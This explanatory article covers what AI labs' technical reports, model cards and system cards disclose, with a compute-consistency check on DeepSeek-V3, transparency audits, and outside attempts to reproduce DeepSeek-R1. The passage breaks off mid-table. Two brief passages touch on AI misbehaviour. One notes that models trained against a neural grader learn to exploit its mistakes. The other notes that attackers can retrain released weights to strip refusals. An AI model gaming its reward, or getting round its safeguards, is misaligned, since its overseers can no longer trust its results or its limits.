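# What AI labs' technical reports make possible: replication, safety scrutiny and competition

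## What does a technical report contain, and what can be released beside it?

A technical report is a paper in which an AI lab describes how it designed and trained one of its models and how the model scored on tests. Labs usually publish these papers when the model comes out, without peer review. Some fill more than fifty pages with equations and settings, while others contain little besides scores. A lab may also release the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model. A few organisations also release the training text, the code, and copies of the model saved partway through training.

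Researchers may use this material to repeat the work, safety testers may use it to look for dangerous behaviour, and competitors may use it to build something similar. The report and the weights help with different parts of these jobs, so what each group can do depends on which of them the lab has released.

### From raw text to finished model

To build a language model, a lab first gathers web pages, code, books and papers, removes junk and duplicates, and splits the rest into tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. In its report on the DeepSeek-V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) says it collected more than 32 trillion tokens. It names broad categories, such as mathematics, code and long documents, and mentions filtering out templated and automatically generated web pages, but it doesn't give the sources or the proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025)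 describes a model whose training text is public. Anyone can download the mix of 5.9 trillion tokens that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) prepared for the model, as well as the pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 drew the mix.

The lab also chooses an architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that turns a sequence of tokens into a prediction of the next one. Large models are stacks of several dozen similar layers, and many now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks (the experts) but uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the individual weights), but only 49 billion are active for each token, because each of its 61 layers uses 6 of its 384 experts, plus one that processes every token. For architectural details that the V4 report doesn't specify, DeepSeek refers readers to the settings of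 DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model, so readers need both reports for a complete description.

When a lab releases a model's weights, the architecture is the part of the recipe where a report adds the least information, because the lab has to disclose the shape of the layers for anyone to run the model. Training settings, such as the number of tokens used, can't be read from the weights.

Pretraining comes next and usually takes most of the computing power. The model's weights start as random numbers, and the model predicts each next token in the collection. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimiser nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. DeepSeek reports that it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which makes at least 350,000 updates. It also gives the learning rate (the size of each nudge), which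 stayed at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the run and fell to a tenth of that near the end.

The V4 report also describes what went wrong in training. There were loss spikes, or sudden jumps in prediction error, and they recurred even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make worse. It found two remedies, though it says it does not fully understand why either works. One is to have that mechanism use slightly older weights than the rest of the network, which takes about 20% more time while in use. The other is to clip certain values inside the experts at 10. Readers could not learn any of this from the weights, and a team facing the same spikes would probably value it more than the tables of scores.

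A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so, commonly in two steps. The lab first fine-tunes the model on example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a fixed rule or another model grades them, and the optimiser makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. DeepSeek trained separate specialists this way for areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. It names its algorithms and describes its graders, but refers to its earlier papers for many of the settings. OpenAI gives much less detail about gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says little about the method except that the techniques resemble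 those behind o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

Readers cannot tell from evaluation scores alone which component helped. To find out, a lab runs ablations, which are pairs of training runs that differ only in whether they include one component. V4-Flash, the smaller model in the V4 series, beats the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests of the pretrained models with fewer than half the parameters. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training together, but all three changed at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

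### Reports, model cards and system cards

A model card sets out what a model is for, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. A system card covers similar ground for a whole product, including the model and the filters, instructions and monitoring around it. OpenAI said it chose the term "model card" for gpt-oss because other people will build the models into their own systems and make their own decisions about safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

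A system card can be long and careful yet disclose almost nothing about how the model was built. According to its own summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pre-deployment evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify, among other things, which tests it had constructed after training. This clarification is useful to safety researchers but doesn't reveal the model's size. European law now adds another document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the quantity of data as a range for each modality, such as text or images, and covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle.

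The labels are used loosely, though, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. The gpt-oss model card contains exact layer and expert counts. It also includes a figure for computing time, 2.1 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip on which labs train models), while DeepSeek's chapter on pretraining V4 includes no such figure.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. The 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the mix of datasets, the total training compute, and the batch sizes and learning rates for eight versions of the model, though OpenAI did not release the weights. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and that it had been trained further with human feedback after pretraining. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware,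 the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. The report includes a graph showing that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller runs, but the graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so it does not reveal the absolute amount.

In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI published system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-5 but, for several other later models, little more than web pages listing context lengths, output limits and intended uses. They concluded that the newer models have wider practical use but come with less detail for researchers. Other developers went the opposite way in the same years. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build Olmo, lists Meta's OPT, which came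 out in May 2022 with a logbook of its training. It then lists a long run of models with downloadable weights, from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to later models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

### Levels of release

The most restrictive arrangement is hosted access only. The lab runs the model on its own machines, users send it text through a website or a programming interface, and the lab can alter or withdraw the model at any time. A lab that releases the weights gives up that control. OpenAI noted of gpt-oss that once the weights are out, determined attackers can retrain the model to bypass its refusals, and the company cannot add protections or revoke access. Some open-weight releases come with a report that describes the training in enough detail for a skilled team to attempt something similar with its own data. A fully open release adds the training data, the training code and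 usually the intermediate checkpoints.

| | Claude Fable 5 | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of release | Hosted access only | Open weights | Open weights, detailed report | Fully open |
| Main document | System card | Model card | Technical report | Technical report |
| Parameters (active) | Undisclosed | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 32 billion (all) |
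| Account of pretraining data | "Proprietary mix" | "Trillions of tokens", main subjects | 33 trillion tokens, broad categories | The data itself |
| Available to download | Nothing | Final weights, tokeniser, sample tools | Final weights, some low-level code | Weights, data, code, logs, checkpoints |

The "undisclosed" in the first column comes from ApX's catalogue page *Claude Fable 5*. The two middle columns differ in degree. The gpt-oss card is as exact as the DeepSeek report on architecture but less so on training, and its passage on pretraining gives no learning rate, batch size or token count. Lambert also treats openness as a spectrum, though he keeps the term "open source" for releases that include training data and code. He places NVIDIA's Nemotron models partway along the spectrum because NVIDIA releases much of their data but not all.

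Licences govern what people may do with the files, regardless of how much the lab has disclosed. According to Lambert, DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence and gpt-oss uses the similar Apache 2.0, while Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model above a revenue threshold of $20 million.

### What outsiders can repeat or check

People use "replication" for at least three activities, and these need very different materials.

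Reproduction means repeating the training procedure independently and getting a comparable result. It requires the data, or instructions good enough to collect an equivalent, along with the code or a complete list of settings, and enough computing power. It also requires the original test set-up, to check whether the results are comparable. Getting an identical model is harder. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which thousands of chips add their numbers changes the last digits, and these differences grow over a long run. DeepSeek wrote special low-level code for V4 that fixes the order, aiming to make repeated runs agree bit for bit. This helps its own engineers find faults, but outsiders still cannot repeat the run because they lack the data.

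Re-evaluation means testing a finished model again without retraining it. The tester needs the model, the test questions and the exact test conditions, which can change the score substantially. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at its low reasoning setting and 92.5% at its high one, both without tools. OpenAI also warns that the model performs best only with its own chat format, and that users should remove the reasoning from earlier turns in long conversations. A tester who missed these instructions could get a much lower score and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated. Hosted access is enough for many re-evaluations, but only while the lab keeps the same version running, which is not a concern with downloaded weights.

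Checking a published analysis takes the fewest resources of the three. Someone redoes the calculation using the materials behind a claim, such as individual test answers, training logs or the dataset. This may not require a GPU, but it does require those materials, and most labs publish only the totals.

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need data, code, checkpoints, evaluations and the training process to reproduce results, test limitations and assess safety claims. That seems right for reproduction, but re-evaluation requires less, since anyone with the weights and a clear description of the test can do much of it. Ai2 also has a stake in the argument, because full openness distinguishes it from larger labs.

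### A check on DeepSeek-V3

Sometimes a handful of totals is enough for a useful check. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. The GPT-3 paper used the same rule to calculate its own total of 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

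For V3, DeepSeek published 37 billion active parameters (out of 671 billion), 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, and 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. The sum goes as follows:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 2.788 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds
- 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.0 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 330 trillion operations per second on each chip

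The hours include about 124,000 for later stages, whose tokens aren't in the token count. Excluding those hours raises the speed only slightly, to about 340 trillion.

The implied speed is within an H800's limits. *DeepSeek Debates*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower network connections. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the coarser 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of V3. The implied speed is therefore a third of the 16-bit limit and a sixth of the 8-bit limit. No training run reaches these limits, because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work.

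Olmo 3 is a better comparison than the rated maximum. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960 tokens a second on each H100, which by the same rule is about 376 trillion operations. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took 9.5 days on 512 chips and 35 days on 1,024, or about 300 trillion operations a second per chip, including time lost to crashes and restarts. DeepSeek's figure lies between the two. The comparison is rough because Olmo 3 has no experts and used 16-bit arithmetic, but the V3 figure looks plausible. If DeepSeek had reported a quarter of the hours, the implied speed would have been about 1,300 trillion, and readers would have had good reason to doubt it.

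The check only tests whether V3's reported active parameters, training tokens and GPU hours are consistent with each other, and a lab could invent three consistent numbers. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the active parameters, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek about the tokens and hours.

Even this modest test can't be run for most other models, because at least one number is missing. The rule gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro, three times as many as for V3, but the pretraining chapter doesn't report GPU-hours to compare with this figure. The token count for gpt-oss-120b isn't public, but working backwards from its published GPU-hours at V3's speed gives about 80 trillion tokens, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V4. The dataset may have been that large, but it seems likelier that the chips ran well below that speed or that much of the time went on reinforcement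 learning. The model card doesn't include enough information to tell. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* relays OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, but that number isn't enough for an estimate without a duration or a token count.

The best-known number about V3 is its cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Interconnects' newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's caveat that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. These omitted costs may be large. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it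 shared with the trading firm High-Flyer and used for much besides V3. That is an outside estimate, and it can't be converted into a cost for V3.

Ettinger and colleagues cite the V3 figure as an example of how labs report cost, but prefer to report elapsed time. Their first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour. That total includes work beyond pretraining, such as four parallel fine-tuning runs at different learning rates and at least a day of reinforcement learning lost to unstable runs. It excludes the earlier research in which Ai2 developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

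## How much do labs disclose, and is it rising or falling?

Labs that release a model's weights usually disclose its size, its architecture and how much text they trained it on, but almost no lab describes that text in detail. Three audits from December 2025 to November 2026 support both points but are less clear on whether disclosure is falling. Meta, OpenAI and Mistral disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, but the decline across the industry looks smaller than the best-known figure suggests.

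### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities began scoring AI companies in 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model at the time, with one point for each yes. Of these questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and training methods. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, test results and risks. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company polices misuse.

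The average score was 41 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. From 2024 to 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI from 49 to 35 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second to last in 2025.

The fall of 17 points overstates the change, because the researchers did not score the same companies in both years. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points and pulled the 2025 figure down. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only 5 or 6 points. Seven of them fell, while IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells models to businesses, rose by 16.

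Even the smaller figure reflects changes in the questions as well as changes in disclosure. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest from old ones. They also made several harder. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

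Company participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers compiled answers for the other six companies it scored from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. Some of the six may simply be more secretive, but a company that writes its own report can also reveal facts it has never published. In 2024, the first year the researchers asked for reports, companies disclosed new information on about 17 questions each, which explains much of that year's rise in scores. Mistral's score fell 37 points in 2025, perhaps partly because it had written its own report in 2024 but did not in 2025. Its main model had also changed from one with downloadable weights to a closed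 one.

Specific facts that companies have stopped disclosing are better evidence of decline than the averages. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure for its next model. Meta had earlier said it used 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours. Wan and colleagues count Meta's change as a loss, which seems harsh. Readers need GPU-hours to check a reported training run for consistency, as with DeepSeek-V3, and a chip count without a duration is of little use for that.

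Llama 4 is also the clearest case of a missing report. Meta had published technical reports for Llama 1, 2 and 3.1, but it published none for Llama 4, its main model of 2025. Outsiders could still download the weights and examine the architecture, but for details of the training they had to rely on a model card and whatever else Meta chose to mention. Google published a model card and a technical report for Gemini 2.5, but late. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Such a delay probably matters more for a closed model, because until the documents appear, outsiders have neither the weights nor an account of the model, even though people may already be using it.

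Wan and colleagues conclude that companies that release their models' weights are more transparent on average, but that releasing weights does not guarantee transparency. The five companies whose main model had downloadable weights averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight with closed models. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, but DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) scored below the closed-model average. Without IBM, the open-weight average drops to 39.

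A company's total score is also a poor guide to how much it says about building its model. Anthropic scored 46 points, well ahead of DeepSeek, but earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and methods. DeepSeek earned at least 7 of those 34, including 4 of the 9 for computing power, and lost many of its points on matters such as usage statistics and monitoring after release. A team that wants to repeat the training would therefore learn more from DeepSeek, although Anthropic's disclosures would be more useful to a regulator interested in misuse.

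IBM earned all 34 of those points, so full disclosure is at least possible for a commercial developer. It also published an estimate that a Granite model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and the experiments behind it. The final pretraining run was a fifth of the total. DeepSeek's proportions may be quite different, but IBM's give some idea of how much a figure like V3's $5.576 million can leave out.

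IBM's example may not apply to the largest models. Granite is small, and IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about data. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most.

### From one release to the next

Annual company scores can't show whether a developer keeps up its standards from one model to the next. To examine this, *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's questions, all about pretraining, to 41 releases from 17 families of models with downloadable weights. ChatGPT drafted the scores from technical reports and other official documents, and both authors checked every score. The second author checked existing records instead of scoring afresh, so the audit has no independent measure of its reliability.

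The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.07. The lowest score among the fully open releases was 14, and the highest among the open-weight ones was 10.

The definitions account for part of this gap. Islam and Zaman classed a release as fully open when its developer gave substantial access to the training code and to the data, or to information for reproducing the work. Two of the 24 questions cover nearly the same criteria, namely whether the developer released training code and whether it described the data well enough for others to reassemble it. Every fully open release earned both points, and no open-weight release earned either.

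Four more questions, about licensed data and data from the developer's own users, also favour the fully open group, though less obviously. A developer can earn the points by stating that it used no such data, which is easy for a project that trains only on public text. The fully open releases earned 54 of the 56 points available, and the open-weight releases earned 5 of 108.

With all six questions left out, the averages are 10.2 and 5.0 out of 18, and the groups overlap. Meta's first Llama scores 10, while Ai2's first OLMo scores 9. Fully open releases still disclose about twice as much by this measure, so the difference is real. But the clean separation between the groups comes largely from how the authors drew the categories and chose the questions.

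Islam and Zaman measured change by comparing each release with the next one in its family. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Some of the later models are also not true successors. One comparison is between Microsoft's Phi 4 and a smaller model that also handles images.

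| Family | Scores of successive releases (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo (Ai2) | 15, 17, 17 |

DeepSeek's decline is the steadiest. With V3 it gained a point for naming its hardware but lost two for no longer adequately explaining how and why it processed its data. It lost the hardware point with V3.2. With V4-Flash it lost the point for saying whether the model derives from an earlier one. It still earns three points, for describing the stages of training, describing their objectives and giving the amount of data.

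The fall in DeepSeek's score from 6 to 3 shows that it now discloses less about how it processes its data and about the ancestry of its models, but not that its reports have become thinner overall. The V4 report includes learning rates, batch sizes and a frank account of the loss spikes. None of the 24 questions covers architecture, optimiser settings or failures during training, so adding such detail would not raise DeepSeek's score. An engineer who already has a good dataset may well find the V4 report more useful than the earlier ones, though someone who wants to know how DeepSeek filtered its data will find it less useful.

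Meta's disclosure of Llama's training data fell and then partly recovered. For the first Llama, Meta named seven sources and their shares. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 67%, and C4, a cleaned dataset drawn from the same archive, made up 15%. GitHub, Wikipedia and books contributed 4.5% each, and the rest came from scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it again gave percentages, but by type of content, with 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The score recovered from 6 to 8 because Meta described its filtering and hardware more fully. Meta still did not name its sources, so a team could not start assembling a similar dataset as it could from the list for the first Llama.

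A lab's total score can stay the same while its disclosures change. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but with Olmo 3, Ai2 gained three points for documenting its web crawling, the subject areas of its data and its hardware. It lost three because it no longer met the requirements on total training compute, the provider of that compute and the model's ancestry.

The scoring is strict, so a zero often means an incomplete answer. Meta reported a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 but earned no point because it did not explain how it arrived at the number. None of the 41 releases earned the point for giving an outside party access to the data, not even Olmo 3, whose data anyone can download. This is probably because the question requires the developer to name such a party.

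### Do labs test what they say is new?

A report can describe a new component in detail without giving evidence that it helps. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined how often labs provide such evidence in a random sample of 40 reports. The sample came from 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used collection of code for running language models.

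In 28 of the 40 reports, labs claimed that some part of the architecture or training was new, for a total of 73 claims. They reported a controlled ablation for 19 of these claims, keeping model size, data and token count the same. For another 20, they reported a comparison in which other things also changed, and for the remaining 34 they reported no comparison. Only four reports included a controlled ablation for each of their claims.

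Türkoğlu found no clear trend. In 2025, only 3 of 27 claims had a controlled test, but nine of the 27 came from a single report, on the model LongCat-Flash, and none of those nine had one. DeepSeek's share did fall, from two of three claims in its V3 report to none of three in its V4 report.

A component may work even if the report includes no test of it. The lab may have tried it on small models and left the results out, or other researchers may have tested it before. A full-scale ablation would also mean training the model a second time without the component, and few labs would pay for that when they could spend the money on a better model.

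But the fact that a good model contains a component is weak evidence that the component helps. A model's performance also depends on its data, size, length of training and many smaller choices. If these are good enough, the model can do well with a part that adds nothing or does slight harm. There is reason to expect such parts, because Narang and colleagues (2021), whom Türkoğlu cites, tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not improve performance. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

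Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 proposed components help. Labs with strong models can't easily tell which ones these are, so they adopt 60% of the components that help and 50% of those that don't. Their models would contain 18 helpful components and 35 unhelpful ones. A component from one of these models would have a 34% chance of being helpful, hardly better than the 30% for any proposal. Reliable ablations would let the labs drop more of the unhelpful components, so a component's presence in a strong model would be much stronger evidence that it helps.

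Even a controlled comparison can mislead if each version was trained only once. Training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers give somewhat different results, so a small improvement may be luck. Four of the 40 reports, all published before 2024, mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread across runs. Repeating a full pretraining run is very expensive, but a lab could at least state that it ran the experiment once.

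Eight reports included comparisons for which the lab had rerun all the other labs' models under one set-up, while 22 included at least some scores copied from elsewhere. Changing only the reasoning setting moved gpt-oss-120b's score on AIME by about 40 percentage points, so a copied score may differ from a lab's own for reasons unrelated to the models.

Türkoğlu counted 29 reports that gave the number of training tokens, 12 that gave the training compute and 2 that described the data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Only the report for Ai2's OLMoE included all three.

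The count of two is the least reliable of these. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the reports, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that each supporting quotation appears in the report, but no human had checked the coding at the time of publication. The coders agreed well on tokens and compute, but on the data mixture their agreement was only 0.30 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also recorded the first OLMo report as containing no usable account of the data, although Islam and Zaman gave the same release the point for data that others can reassemble. This may be because Türkoğlu's coders read only the report, while Islam and Zaman also consulted datasets and other official material. The safest conclusion is that very few reports describe the mixture fully, but the exact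 number is uncertain.

If anything, the sample probably overstates how much the field discloses. Of the library's 171 language-model architectures, 80 have no link to a paper in their documentation, so Türkoğlu could not include them.

### What labs usually give and what they withhold

The three audits overlap enough to compare how often developers disclose particular facts. In the table, the 13 companies come from the Transparency Index, the open-weight and fully open releases from Islam and Zaman's audit, and the 40 reports from Türkoğlu's.

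| Fact disclosed | 13 companies | 27 open-weight releases | 14 fully open releases | 40 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | 5 | 23 | 14 | 29 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Training compute | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 1 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Code for training the model | 1 | 0 | 14 | Not scored |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not scored |

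The figures for compute disclosure differ partly because the studies used different standards. Wan and colleagues, like Islam and Zaman, required the total number of operations and an explanation of how the developer measured it. Türkoğlu's coders accepted the number of chips and how long they were used.

Labs that release weights usually give the model's size, architecture and number of training tokens. Size and architecture come with the weights, so the token count is the main one of the three that they volunteer. Developers of closed models often give none of these. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic model information, which includes size and architecture.

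Labs usually withhold the origin and make-up of their data. Only 5 of the 27 open-weight releases came with a full list of how the developer acquired its data, and only one, the first Llama, came with the names of the largest public datasets. None came with a complete breakdown by subject area. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Islam and Zaman credited 14 releases under criteria from that definition, so releases with such information do exist, but they don't seem to be the ones that attract the most attention.

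No developer in either the index or Islam and Zaman's audit fully reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This is a serious gap because a model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published test scores, and readers cannot tell how much of any score comes from memorization. Some developers report part of this overlap. Meta, for example, searched Llama 3.1's training data for passages that matched test questions and published results for several important tests, though not for all of them. The zero in the table matters less for the fully open releases, since anyone who can download the training data can run the same search.

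## Could outsiders reproduce DeepSeek-R1 from its report?

Outsiders reproduced R1's training method, but not the model itself. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, with a paper describing its training. Within about two months, several groups had applied the method to smaller public models, and two reached the score DeepSeek had reported for a model of that size. None of these groups repeated the run on DeepSeek's own base model, which has 671 billion parameters. They had to work out much that the paper left out, and they found reasons to doubt part of DeepSeek's explanation of why the method works.

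### The recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek built from V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3. Most groups tried to reproduce the simpler one, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, skipping the usual fine-tuning on example answers. It gave V3-Base questions in mathematics, coding and logic, with an instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. A program graded each attempt, comparing mathematics answers with a reference answer and running code against test cases. It rewarded correct results and correct use of the tags. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the grader because, in long runs, models tend to learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

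DeepSeek turned these rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO calculates an "advantage" for each one by comparing its reward with those of the others:

advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

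Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

- The correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The optimiser then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model must therefore get a question right at least occasionally for training on it to help.

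GRPO also limits each update through clipping, which ignores further changes once the probability of an output has moved beyond a set ratio of its old value. A small penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also uses clipping, but it needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. GRPO saves the memory and computing time this network would take.

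At each step of the R1-Zero run, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also wrote much longer answers and more often checked its work or started again. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment", in which a partly trained version interrupted its solution with "Wait, wait" and went back over it.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added several stages to make R1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate new solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 involved reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8%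 on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but it followed instructions much better.

DeepSeek released the weights of both models, code for running R1, and six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta that it had fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples. It did not release the training code or data. The January paper gave few of the training settings and, as heise's *Deepseek-R1* notes, no figures for cost or hardware. A longer version, published in September 2025 after peer review at *Nature*, gave the batch sizes, learning rates and most other settings, but it came too late for the first groups that tried to repeat the work.

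### Attempts to repeat it

These groups had a convenient target because DeepSeek had also tried the R1-Zero method on Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 training steps, this model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek did not release it, but anyone could download the same base and try to match the score. DeepSeek ran the experiment to compare reinforcement learning with distillation, and the same base scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's examples. Anyone who just wanted a good small model was better off fine-tuning on R1's answers, which requires access to R1 but not the paper.

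Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, started its Open-R1 project in January 2025 to rebuild the missing data and code in public. Its dataset OpenR1-Math-220k contains mathematics problems with solutions generated by R1, so this part reproduced the distillation and not the reinforcement learning. Hugging Face also published Math-Verify, a tool that checks whether two mathematical answers are equivalent, which later reproductions used to compute rewards. In TinyZero, a much smaller test, Jiayi Pan and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on a number puzzle for less than $30 and saw it begin to check its own attempts. This suggested that the method could work elsewhere, but a score on one puzzle can't be compared with R1's results.

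A more serious attempt came from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. In *DAPO* (2025) they report that their first GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B reached only 30% on AIME, against DeepSeek's 47%. Other groups had had similar trouble, and the researchers suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper. They then added changes one after another:

| Change | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 score |
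|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning earned a penalty for running out of room | 36% |
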